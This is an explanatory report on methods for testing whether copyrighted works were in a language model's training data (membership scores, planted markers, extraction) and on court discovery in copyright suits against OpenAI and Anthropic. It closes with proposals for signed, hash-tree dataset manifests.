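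Suppose the novelist has a program write 1,000 meaningless sentences. She picks one at random, hides it in the web version of her book and keeps the other 999 private. After a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000. If the model had never trained on her page, the hidden sentence would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest loss. She knows this false-positive rate without a reference model or a set of similar books because she chose the sentence at random.

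She should also be able to prove that she didn't choose the marker after seeing the results. To do this, she could lodge a commitment to the full list and her choice with a timestamping service before publishing the page. If she put a different marker in each edition, a positive result could also indicate which edition the developer had copied, which the other tests can't do.

But a marker can't help if developers collected the book before the marker was added. It may also leave no detectable trace. The OLMo 2 results suggest that a model would need to see the marker several times, but developers often remove repeated text and may strip out hidden text when cleaning a page. Ertan and colleagues note that paraphrasing can also defeat watermarks.

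### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals into a collection-level test, also known as dataset inference. The test compares the model's scores on articles the developer may have used with its scores on articles the developer can't have used. Finding suitable articles for the second group is the difficult part.

The OLMo 2 experiment shows that poorly chosen comparison texts can make the test badly wrong. Training on some arXiv papers also improved the model's predictions for arXiv papers outside its training data, and this improvement was larger than the additional effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Using more papers would not have corrected the error.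 Similarly, a model trained on many crime novels may predict an unused crime novel better than an unused romance.

The comparison articles must therefore match the published ones in subject, style and period, but must never have been available to the developer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that owners rarely keep such a set. If they disclose one in a dispute, developers could train on it, which would spoil it for later tests. The paper proposes having a model write imitations of the owner's work, then correcting for the differences between real and synthetic text. This could help owners who have no such set, but any difference that the correction misses could produce a false positive.

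*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test for whether a collection of texts was used to train a model. The test uses the model's output and doesn't need token probabilities. Its accuracy varied by data source. On one small model, it most often missed training data from arXiv and most often raised false alarms for Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, apparently because of their distinctive style.

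A publisher could prepare for a dispute over training data by copying the design of the OLMo 2 experiment. It could write two versions of a minor paragraph in each article, publish the one that a coin flip selects, and store the other securely. After a few hundred articles, it would have pairs of published and unpublished paragraphs matched in subject, style and date. It would still need access to the model's token probabilities, or a test that works without them.

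### What the tests can establish

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership score for one document | Token probabilities, a close reference model and similar unused documents | Weak evidence that the document, or a near-copy, was in the training data |
| Collection-level test | Many documents and a matching set that the developer can't have used | The training data included a substantial part of the collection |
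| Extraction | Access to the model and a copy of the work | The recovered passages were in the training data, from some source |
| Planted marker | A random marker published before the developer collected its data | The training data included text from the marked copy |

None of these tests can support a developer's claim that it excluded a work. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case against Meta, was in the Llama models' training data, but Cooper and colleagues extracted less than 0.4% of it from each model they tested. If Meta had falsely denied using the book, it could have cited that accurate result as support.

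An extraction attempt may also fail only because the tester used the wrong method. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested when they used 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% when they used 800-token prompts. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter because of its safeguards, so the refusal isn't evidence that the rest of the book was missing from its training data.

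A negative result is stronger evidence against heavy use. Banaei and colleagues' test caught about 79% of papers that appeared eight times, so a negative result would lower a 50% chance that a paper appeared eight times to about 18%. The paper could still have appeared once. A negative result from a well-designed collection-level test might indicate that a developer is unlikely to have used a newspaper's whole archive, but the test could easily miss a few dozen articles.

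A developer can sometimes make a better argument from dates. If a book came out after the developer had finished collecting data for every stage of training, the model almost certainly didn't train on it, unless the text had leaked or appeared in an earlier form. The developer would need dated collection records to prove this.

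## Obtaining training data and records through the courts

A developer's own records can settle questions that tests on a finished model can't, and in the United States a plaintiff can use discovery to demand them. The most detailed public example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which the federal courts have combined from several lawsuits. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, the Daily News, other news publishers and a group of authors who want to represent a class. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes over evidence. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked for a favourable ruling in September 2026, ahead of a possible trial.

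### The steps of discovery

A company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. This duty applies even if the plaintiff sends no letter, but if a letter names the datasets, logs and messages to keep, the company will struggle to argue later that it didn't realise they were relevant. The plaintiff can then use the other steps below, often several at once.

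| Step | What it can give the plaintiff | Where it tends to fail for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation demand | Proof that the developer knew which evidence to keep | The developer may already have deleted the data |
| Document requests | Existing datasets, code, logs and messages | The developer runs the search, and usually need not create a list that doesn't exist |
| Requests for admission | A yes or no on a stated fact, such as whether a dataset contained a certain book | The developer may answer that it can't tell after a reasonable inquiry |
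| Inspection protocol | Agreed rules for searching data that is too large or sensitive to hand over | The search runs on the developer's machines |
| Protective order | Access to confidential material, for named people and for this case only | Other rightsholders can't see the material |
| Corporate-representative deposition | Sworn answers from a witness who speaks for the company | The witness may be badly prepared |
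| Motion to compel | A court order to produce what the developer has withheld | It takes time, and the judge may narrow the request |

A plaintiff can also subpoena third parties, such as a cloud provider or a company that supplied a dataset. Judges can refuse or limit any of these demands if the evidence is irrelevant or would cost too much to produce for what it adds to the case.

### A request for every sample

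The Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and sent it a preservation letter four weeks later. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' brief supporting a later motion for sanctions, describes what followed. It is one side's account, and redactions hide much of the testimony it cites.

In February 2024 the Times asked for documents about OpenAI's use of its articles in training, and for a "complete listing of every data sample in the Training Datasets". Such a list could have supported claims that an article was used in training or that it was not. OpenAI instead offered to let the publishers inspect "the pretraining data for models used for ChatGPT", as far as it could find that data "after a reasonable search". The offer left out data used only in later stages of training and anything OpenAI failed to find, so even a flawless search of the offered data could not have proved that an article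 was absent from training.

The authors tried a more direct route by asking OpenAI to admit or deny that each of their works was in the training data, then asked the court to compel answers. With a clear admission for each book, they would not have needed to search for that book just to prove it was included.

OpenAI later conceded much less than this. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' cases, OpenAI accepts for that motion only that it used "one or more" of 212 books in pretraining some of its models. It doesn't identify the books, and it could dispute the point at trial. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the concession more broadly, stating that the defendants "do not dispute that they copied Plaintiffs' works". An expert who relies on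 the concession should use OpenAI's wording.

### One room in San Francisco

At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it did "not currently have tools" to search the training datasets efficiently, and that a search would take a very long time whichever side did it. OpenAI estimates that training a useful language model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words.

OpenAI proposed an inspection environment, and Wang ordered the parties to set one up. The publishers' lawyers and experts would search the data on laptops provided by OpenAI, in a single room in San Francisco. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices there, so their teams flew across the country. The publishers told the court about nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they needed and had shut down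 searches that were still running.

In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the programs and search results the publishers had stored on one of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) set aside for the inspection. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its results. It maintains that no data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

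Neither side claims that the erasure destroyed any training data. But repeating a search over a huge dataset takes time, and without the folder structure an expert may struggle to show which result came from which dataset. An inspection protocol should therefore specify the software in advance, provide permanent storage, and forbid unannounced changes to the machines. It should also let the expert take away a log of each search and the hashes of the files searched, to help show later exactly what the search covered.

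The publishers spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run for them. They now want OpenAI to pay for the hundreds of hours their lawyers and experts spent on this and other disputes over evidence.

### What OpenAI could already search

In June 2025 OpenAI handed over some datasets from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted text. The project produced a filter, and OpenAI's brief in the authors' cases describes one that compares a model's output with selected passages from the training data. Checking output against all the training data would be infeasible, so OpenAI ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to reproduce.

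The publishers allege that OpenAI built tools to search its training data for their articles as part of this project, and that it already had these tools when they sued. If so, OpenAI's September 2024 statement was at best incomplete. The publishers first saw the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email from OpenAI. They got sworn testimony about what the project had done only after almost two more years.

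That testimony came from Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's corporate representative on the subject, who had signed five declarations for the court. The publishers first questioned him in January 2026. Wang found that the objections during this deposition and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" a fair examination of the company. She ordered him to return for another three and a half hours, according to a news report reproduced on a copyright blog by Currier, and postponed a decision on sanctions. He testified again on 8 April, after the period for gathering facts had ended.

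The public version of the publishers' brief blacks out most of what Monaco said about the searches, so outsiders can't compare his words with OpenAI's earlier statement. There may be an innocent explanation, since a tool for finding one newspaper's articles in certain datasets might not be able to search all the training data for every plaintiff's works. OpenAI told the court that Giraffe was an attempt to answer "a different question" from the publishers', though a closely related one. Even so, partial results would have been far more useful to the publishers than the empty search screen they had in San Francisco in September 2024.

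### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million

Much of the dispute has been about output logs, which record what users asked ChatGPT and how it answered. The logs can show how often ChatGPT reproduces an article for its users, which matters to fair use. They don't record what ChatGPT was trained on, so an article that never appears in them may still have been in the training data.

The publishers first had to stop OpenAI from deleting the logs. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Stein left the order in place in June. He accepted the inference that some users might want to delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI objected that the order covered people unconnected to the case, and says it later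 won back users' control over their chats.

The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, about 0.5% of its logs, and called that "surely more than enough", according to National Law Review. The publishers agreed, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

After asking both sides to explain the dispute, Wang issued an *Order* in November 2025 requiring OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that even conversations without any copied text were relevant to fair use. They are also needed to calculate how often copying occurs, because that rate depends on the total number of conversations. OpenAI (2025) filed objections with Stein, who upheld the order in January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker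 than that of people recorded by a wiretap, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

By then OpenAI had produced the sample, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". On 22 January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, though the publishers complain that some still hide their own names and web addresses.

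In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before it introduced its filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The logs came from two collections that OpenAI had assembled for Project Giraffe, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had strongly resisted producing the larger one. In May it told the publishers that this collection had been available in the inspection environment since April 2025. If so, the publishers had spent months seeking data they could already have searched if they had known where it was.

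Both sides found very little copying in the logs. OpenAI's expert found 14 passages from the authors' books in the 20 million conversations, and all but two were 32 words or shorter. According to OpenAI, the authors found 31 in a larger set of 108 million. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases reports 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' articles, also in 20 million conversations.

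The publishers dispute whether the sample is representative, but even an accurate count of reproductions would reveal little about training, since models don't reproduce most of what they trained on. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* contrasts the 24 reproductions with the 10.8 million articles that the publishers say the defendants took, but both figures could be correct.

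Discovery also let the publishers' experts test models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. OpenAI reports that the experts for three groups of publishers used more than 250 million prompts and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles at issue. In the authors' cases, an expert used 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage extracted was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI notes that this is only 0.62% of the book. A passage that long is strong evidence that the training data included at least that part of the text, though the small percentage may help OpenAI's argument about market harm.

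### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They allege that OpenAI misled them and the court about its ability to search the training data and the logs. They also accuse it of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to delete logs after Wang's order in May 2025. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

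In their motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also ask it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying from their work, and to tell the jury so. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the motion as an escalation of the dispute. The proposed finding concerns what ChatGPT produced, so it would not establish which articles were in the training data.

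OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in August, arguing that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) describes the reply as a defence of routine practices in a heavily litigated case. OpenAI has also accused the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

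The court has supported some of the publishers' complaints. Wang criticised the redactions and the first deposition, and in February 2026 she said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her preservation order. But the claim that OpenAI deliberately misled the court remains an allegation. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion, though it mostly includes events that favour the company.

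### Books1 and Books2

The lawsuits brought by book authors show more clearly what discovery can reveal about training data. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed two datasets called Books1 and Books2 without saying where the books came from. The litigation has since established that they came from LibGen, the pirate library that Anthropic also used.

Stein (2026) writes in *Opinion & Order* that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018. The company made them into two datasets, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI say that two other employees downloaded more books after the first round. They also allege that OpenAI called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and renamed them in the GPT-3 paper to conceal their source.

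OpenAI now accepts that it trained both models on books from LibGen. It says that none of the other models in the case, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, trained on material downloaded from LibGen. This claim covers only LibGen, so those models could still have trained on copies of the same books from elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that some or all of the authors' books, or parts of them, exist on other websites from which it took training data.

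The authors also wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying for the company, said that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's lawyers then told him not to answer further questions, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications about legal advice. That June OpenAI tried to withdraw its references to non-use, and it later said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

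In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion and LibGen. She found that OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons for the deletion that it now called privileged, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed wilfully. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness".

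Stein reversed the ruling on 6 February 2026. He held that OpenAI had not revealed any legal advice by saying that it no longer used the datasets. He found OpenAI's later explanations "inartful" and one of its instructions to Trinh improper, but did not think the company had changed its position enough to lose the privilege. He also distinguished between denying wilful infringement, which the authors have to prove, and claiming to have believed the copying was lawful, which OpenAI has promised not to do. If its employees testified that they had thought the downloads were legal, OpenAI could still lose the privilege.

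Privilege doesn't protect communications made to further a crime or fraud, and the authors argued that this exception applied to OpenAI's communications. Wang rejected the argument because the discussions about deletion came after the downloading, and Stein accepted her conclusion.

In September 2026 the authors told the court that OpenAI had deleted the files "due to legal concerns", and that these were the only two training datasets it had ever deleted. If the second claim is true, non-use seems a weak explanation for the deletion, because OpenAI has presumably stopped using other datasets without deleting them. But the public version of the authors' brief leaves out much of the supporting evidence, and the messages with lawyers remain privileged.

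OpenAI eventually recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. Finding a book in the recovered files is good evidence that OpenAI had a copy, but the court can't infer from a book's absence that OpenAI never trained on it unless some other record shows what the original datasets contained.

### Anthropic still had the files

The authors' lawyers in Bartz v. Anthropic had better evidence because Anthropic had kept its pirated books and their catalogues. Their experts could identify individual books without reconstructing a deleted dataset, though the files didn't establish which books had trained which models. The authors sued in August 2024 and had a ruling on fair use by June 2025. The authors' cases against OpenAI began in 2023 and were still at the fair use stage in September 2026, although the larger number of parties and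 differences between the judges probably account for some of the delay.

In the dispute over the 20 million ChatGPT logs, Wang and the Times both cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. OpenAI replied that another company's decision set no precedent. Even so, a developer that agrees to a large production may make it harder for its competitors to refuse one.

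### Relying on the other side's account

The evidence about LibGen links the pirate library to particular employees, datasets and models, and shows what happened to the files afterwards. OpenAI's published summaries name no pirate library, and a plaintiff could not have established these links from the company's public statements alone.

But much of this evidence is available only to the people in the case. The public version of the authors' brief omits how many books OpenAI downloaded and the identity of at least one other source. A novelist outside the litigation can read that OpenAI used LibGen, but she can't search the recovered datasets for her own book. If the court doesn't certify a class that includes her, she may have to sue and go through much of the same process.

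Plaintiffs also struggle to request evidence they don't know about. The publishers found a lead in a list of search terms, which included the name of an internal project, but they still had to find out what the project did. A plaintiff should ask early for the developer's catalogue of datasets, its deletion records, and the names of any projects that searched training data or tested for copied text. The questions should cover work on safety, deduplication and output filtering, because a developer may not regard these as copyright searches.

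The most basic difficulty is that the developer chooses which files to present as its training data, and an inspector can't tell from those files alone whether any are missing or altered. Testimony can expose a gap, but the witness may rely on the same incomplete records. If OpenAI had saved a signed manifest of Books1 and Books2 when it trained GPT-3, the authors could have checked the recovered files against it to identify what was missing.

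## Recording and signing datasets with software supply-chain tools

A developer can sign a manifest of a dataset like Books1 with the tools software companies already use to sign records of how they build their programs. Companies sign these records partly to guard against attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised the company's build system and inserted malicious code during each build. For a training set, the signed manifest records what the dataset contained on a given date. These tools offer much less protection when the developer itself is under suspicion.

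### How software companies record a build

in-toto, a free framework, records each step in making a piece of software. The project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a "link" file with the command they used and the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If someone alters a file between testing and packaging, the hash leaving one step won't match the hash entering the next. In April 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees open-source projects, made in-toto a graduated project, according to CNCF (2025).

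SLSA's *Software attestations* describes the usual format for such a record. A subject identifies the files by their hashes, a predicate contains the claims about them, and an envelope contains the signature. The predicate can contain any kind of metadata, including a list of datasets.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard a build record is to forge. The table summarizes the levels in SLSA's *Build* track. The last column adapts them to training data, which SLSA doesn't cover.

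| Level | Requirement | What forging the record takes | Possible equivalent for a training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to forge | No data record |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Almost no effort | A manifest from the developer's own script |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one | The training platform signs the list of inputs |
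| 3 | The platform keeps jobs apart and keeps the signing key away from them | A vulnerability that most attackers couldn't exploit | The engineers who run the training can't reach the signing key |

Large developers often run their own training platforms. A record at the equivalent of Level 3 would therefore be more convincing if an independent cloud company ran the platform and held the key.

Sigstore makes signing easier. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that Sigstore links each signature to an online identity, such as a work account, and records both in a transparency log, a public list where entries can be added but not changed. An investigator can use the log to check who signed a file and when, although the identity shows only who controlled the account.

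A bill of materials can carry these records to a customer with the model. Tan and colleagues propose that companies use software to check the records before using someone else's model. The software would admit or block the model, or quarantine it if the evidence was insufficient. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported testing this.

### Recording a page from collection to training

Suppose a developer's crawler downloads the first chapter of the novelist's book from her website. The developer should hash the page exactly as it arrived, because cleaning will change the hash. Next to the hash, it should record the address, the time, the name of the crawler and any licence. It should also save the site's terms and robots.txt file, since both may change.

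The record needs a separate field for how the developer acquired the data, because the same book chapter could have come from the developer's own crawl, a licensed feed, a purchased e-book, a pirate library or another company's dataset. If it came from another company's dataset, the developer can record the name, version and hash of what it received, but it can't reconstruct earlier history that nobody recorded.

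The developer then combines all the records in a hash tree, or Merkle tree, which produces one short value for the whole dataset, called the root. Each document's entry, or leaf, is a hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper about tampering with audio training data, proposes hashing a sample's identifier, label and files together, so that changing a single label changes both the leaf and the root. A developer could protect the source, licence and acquisition route in the same way by including them in each leaf.

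Next, the developer signs the root and has an outside service timestamp it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting dataset hashes in an append-only public log before training starts, so that the developer can't rewrite the record later. In the design from *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program also recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the value is wrong.

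Each filtering step needs its own signed record with the root of the dataset before and after the step, the hash of the filter code and its settings. For Olmo 3, one record would cover the removal of spam and other unwanted pages, and another would cover the removal of duplicates. If the developer also keeps a log of what it removed, an examiner can rerun the filter on a random sample and check that it gives the same results.

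These records would be much more useful to rightsholders if every cleaned document included the hash of its original and the developer kept the addresses of the duplicates it removed. An examiner could use the hash to trace a cleaned document back to its original. A newspaper could use the addresses to find its article even if the surviving copy came from another site.

The final data record should cover the training run's data mix, including the order and any repeats. The developer can attach this record to the model with an in-toto statement whose subject is the hash of the model file and whose predicate contains the root hash of the training data. This ties the claim to one exact file, but showing that the data produced those weights requires other methods, such as repeating parts of the training or using secure hardware.

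### Finding one document among ten billion

A hash tree lets a developer prove that one document is in the dataset without revealing the others. For a dataset of four documents, A to D, the developer hashes each one, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two values together to get the root.

To prove that B is in the dataset, the developer gives the checker B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The checker hashes B, combines the result with the hash of A, and combines that with the combined hash of C and D. If the final value matches the published root, B was in the tree when the developer published the root. To fake the proof, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash.

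The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. A tree with 33 levels holds 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, documents, and one with 34 holds about 17.2 billion, so a proof for a dataset of ten billion documents, roughly the size of Olmo 3's web collection after the removal of duplicates, needs 34 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 1,088 bytes, which is less than a page of plain text.

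The developer has to store much more. Ten billion leaves take up 320 gigabytes and the levels above them take up about the same, for a total of about 640 gigabytes. This is less than 2% of the 36.5 terabytes of web text behind Olmo 3.

Hashing isn't a serious obstacle either. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that speed, a single processor would need about 31 hours to hash 36.5 terabytes, and a developer could divide the work among many processors.

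As with other commitments, the developer should mix a secret random number into each leaf so that the proof for B reveals nothing about the contents of A. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does the same when committing to a model's weights.

### Proving that a file is absent

An ordinary hash tree can't prove an exclusion claim, because the file could be at any leaf. A developer can solve this by sorting the leaves by their hashes, so that each file has only one possible position. To prove that a file is absent, the developer shows two neighbouring leaves, one with a hash just below the file's and one just above. This takes two inclusion proofs, which total at most 2.2 kilobytes for ten billion documents.

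In a dataset with only two files, one containing "Hello" and the other "world", the files' SHA-256 hashes begin 185f8db3 and 486ea462. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, so its leaf would have to fall between the other two. By showing that those two leaves are neighbours, the developer proves that no file containing exactly "hello" is in the dataset.

The dataset does contain the same word with a capital H, though, so the proof is correct but of little use for finding out whether the developer used the word. Similarly, a developer could train on a novel with one comma changed and truthfully prove that the publisher's file was absent. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because routine cleaning changes almost every file.

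If the developer standardizes the text and hashes each sentence separately, one changed comma affects only that sentence's hash. This would make the tree much larger but the proofs only slightly longer. If Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens were divided into pieces of 50 tokens, the tree would have about 119 billion leaves, and each inclusion proof would need 37 hashes instead of 34. The publisher would have to check thousands of sentences, some of which might match only because they were common phrases or quotations. Translations, paraphrases and flashcards based on the novel would still not match.

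A sorted tree has to use hashes that an outsider can compute from a file, so the developer can't mix secret random numbers into them. Each absence proof therefore reveals two plain hashes that someone could try to match by guessing the files' contents. An examiner also has to check that the whole tree is in order, because a dishonest developer could hide a file by putting its leaf in the wrong place. The examiner can do this from the list of hashes without seeing the documents.

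### What researchers have built

Researchers have built working versions of parts of this process, but they have tested them only on small models.

| System | Largest published tests | Measured cost | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Training runs of about four minutes on one computer | About 0.4 seconds per record | TensorFlow only; users can't run their own code |
| Sentry | A model with 1.6 billion weights; datasets of 50,000 images and about 40,000 texts | 5% to 6.5% more storage for the datasets | Nvidia processors only; assumes honest signers |
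| Atlas | Fine-tuning of two kinds of language model | Less than 8% more training time, in preliminary tests | Needs special Intel hardware; no support yet for training across many machines |
| C2PA's guidance | An example with one file in each part of the dataset | None reported | A set of instructions, with no tested system |

AIBoMGen comes closest to providing an independent witness. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a platform where the developer uploads a dataset, a model and the settings, and the platform trains the model. It hashes all inputs and outputs, then issues a signed bill of materials with an in-toto record. The developer never holds the signing key. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

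The platform's record can be trusted only because the platform doesn't let developers run their own code, which they could use to falsify the record. Training a frontier model takes a lot of custom code, so a large developer couldn't use the platform in its present form. The record also starts only when files are uploaded, so if a developer uploads a model it trained elsewhere, the record includes the model's hash but no evidence of its earlier training data.

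Sentry speeds up checking by hashing data on the graphics processors that do the training. Gan and Ghodsi report that this was up to 180 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor for datasets, and up to 269 times as fast for models. For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds the documents' hashes together so that the total doesn't depend on their order. A developer can therefore shuffle data from several suppliers, keep a separate running total for each, and compare the totals with the suppliers' signed values at the end.

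That comparison works if the run uses every document once. Olmo 3's training mix left out some documents and repeated others, so its totals would not match the suppliers' without adjustment. Unlike a hash tree, a total also can't provide short inclusion proofs.

Intel's Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tracks a model through several stages. At each stage, software hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record that contains the previous record's hash. The records go into an extended version of Sigstore's public log. The researchers argue that this can expose data a developer failed to declare. It can do so only if the data passed through a stage that Atlas was monitoring, and a developer could clean or rewrite the data elsewhere first.

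Atlas stores its records in a format from C2PA, a coalition that developed signed histories for photos and videos to help people identify manipulated media. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to datasets and models. A model's record can list its training data as "ingredients", each with an address and a hash. Such a record can't be embedded in a text dataset, so it goes in a separate file.

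The guidance also recommends separate records for the data used to train, test and evaluate a model. Separate records could help in a dispute, because a developer may hold a copy of a work only to test whether its model reproduces it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Software customers usually trust the vendor and worry about intruders, but a rightsholder in a lawsuit suspects the vendor itself. SLSA states that it doesn't address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software and offers no solution to this problem if the source code is closed. Commercial training data is usually closed too, and an outsider can't check it by rebuilding the model.

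*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) discusses the same limitation in signed records of AI coding agents. A valid signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. Koch proposes accepting each source of evidence only for facts it can establish. Under that rule, a hashing tool could establish that a file is unchanged, but not that the developer had a licence for it.

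**Unlisted data.** SLSA's format for build records has a field for files the build process fetched, where a dataset might naturally go, but SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness for this field, even at Level 3. SLSA does require a complete list of the settings through which outsiders can influence a build, so a developer could make the dataset's root one of those settings and block the training machines from all other storage and the internet. An examiner would still have to confirm that the block worked, but this is easier than searching the whole company for unlisted data.

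**False source labels.** An engineer can label a pirated book "licensed" and sign the record, and the signature will still be valid. The best protection is a second record from someone with different interests. A publisher that delivers files under a licence could sign a receipt listing the same hashes as the developer's record. Data Leverage suggests that authors could sign statements that they wrote a work and agreed to its use in training a named model. For scraped pages, an examiner can compare a sample of the developer's records with the websites' server logs.

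A false signed record may still help the opposing party, because it commits the developer to a specific account on a specific date. A witness or a leaked message can later contradict that account. SLSA similarly describes Level 2 as a deterrent to people who face legal or financial risk.

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date. If a developer trained a model in 2024 and signed its first manifest in 2026, the manifest shows only what the developer said in 2026 about the 2024 training, whatever dates it contains. Developers can prevent this by logging the root before training, but a dishonest developer could log several roots and later reveal only the most convenient one. The log entry should therefore identify the training run, and the developer should account for every root it logged.

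### Data that the developer has to delete

A developer may discover that its dataset contains files it can't lawfully keep. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a Stanford investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image collection used in AI training. A developer that finds such images has to delete them but can keep their hashes. An organization that lawfully holds a list of hashes of known abuse images could then confirm that the images had been in the dataset.

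Keeping only the hashes works less well for pirated books. The hash of a publisher's e-book probably won't match that of a pirate's scan, so the hashes alone may not identify the work. The developer should also keep the title, the ISBN and hashes of the standardized text. If a lawsuit is likely, the developer may have to preserve the files themselves, and could ask the court to let a neutral custodian hold them.

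EU privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. Keeping only a plain hash doesn't always satisfy this right, because the hash of an email address may still identify a person to anyone who guesses the address. If the developer hashed the document together with a secret random number, deleting both the document and the number leaves a hash that nobody can practically connect to the person. The rest of the tree still works because other documents' proofs need only the old hash. But the developer can no longer prove that this person's data was in the dataset, even if the person asks.

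For the same reason, a developer shouldn't put records about individuals in a public log that doesn't allow deletion. It can log the root and keep the detailed records in its own systems. After deleting someone's data, it can sign a new root and a statement linking the new root to the old one. This documents a change to the dataset, but it isn't evidence that the data's influence has been removed from the model.

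### Signatures that have to last

Training data records may have to serve as evidence for many years. The Bartz settlement received final approval more than five years after Anthropic's first pirate downloads, and the draft EU procedural rules could give the AI Office up to ten years to impose a fine.

A large enough quantum computer would make many current signatures unsafe, including the ECDSA signatures Sigstore makes. Its owner could work out a developer's secret key from the public one and forge signatures on backdated records. Hashes such as SHA-256 are much less vulnerable, so a root hash that many people had copied from a public log could still be used to verify the dataset's contents. But a court might no longer be able to rely on the signature to show who made the record.

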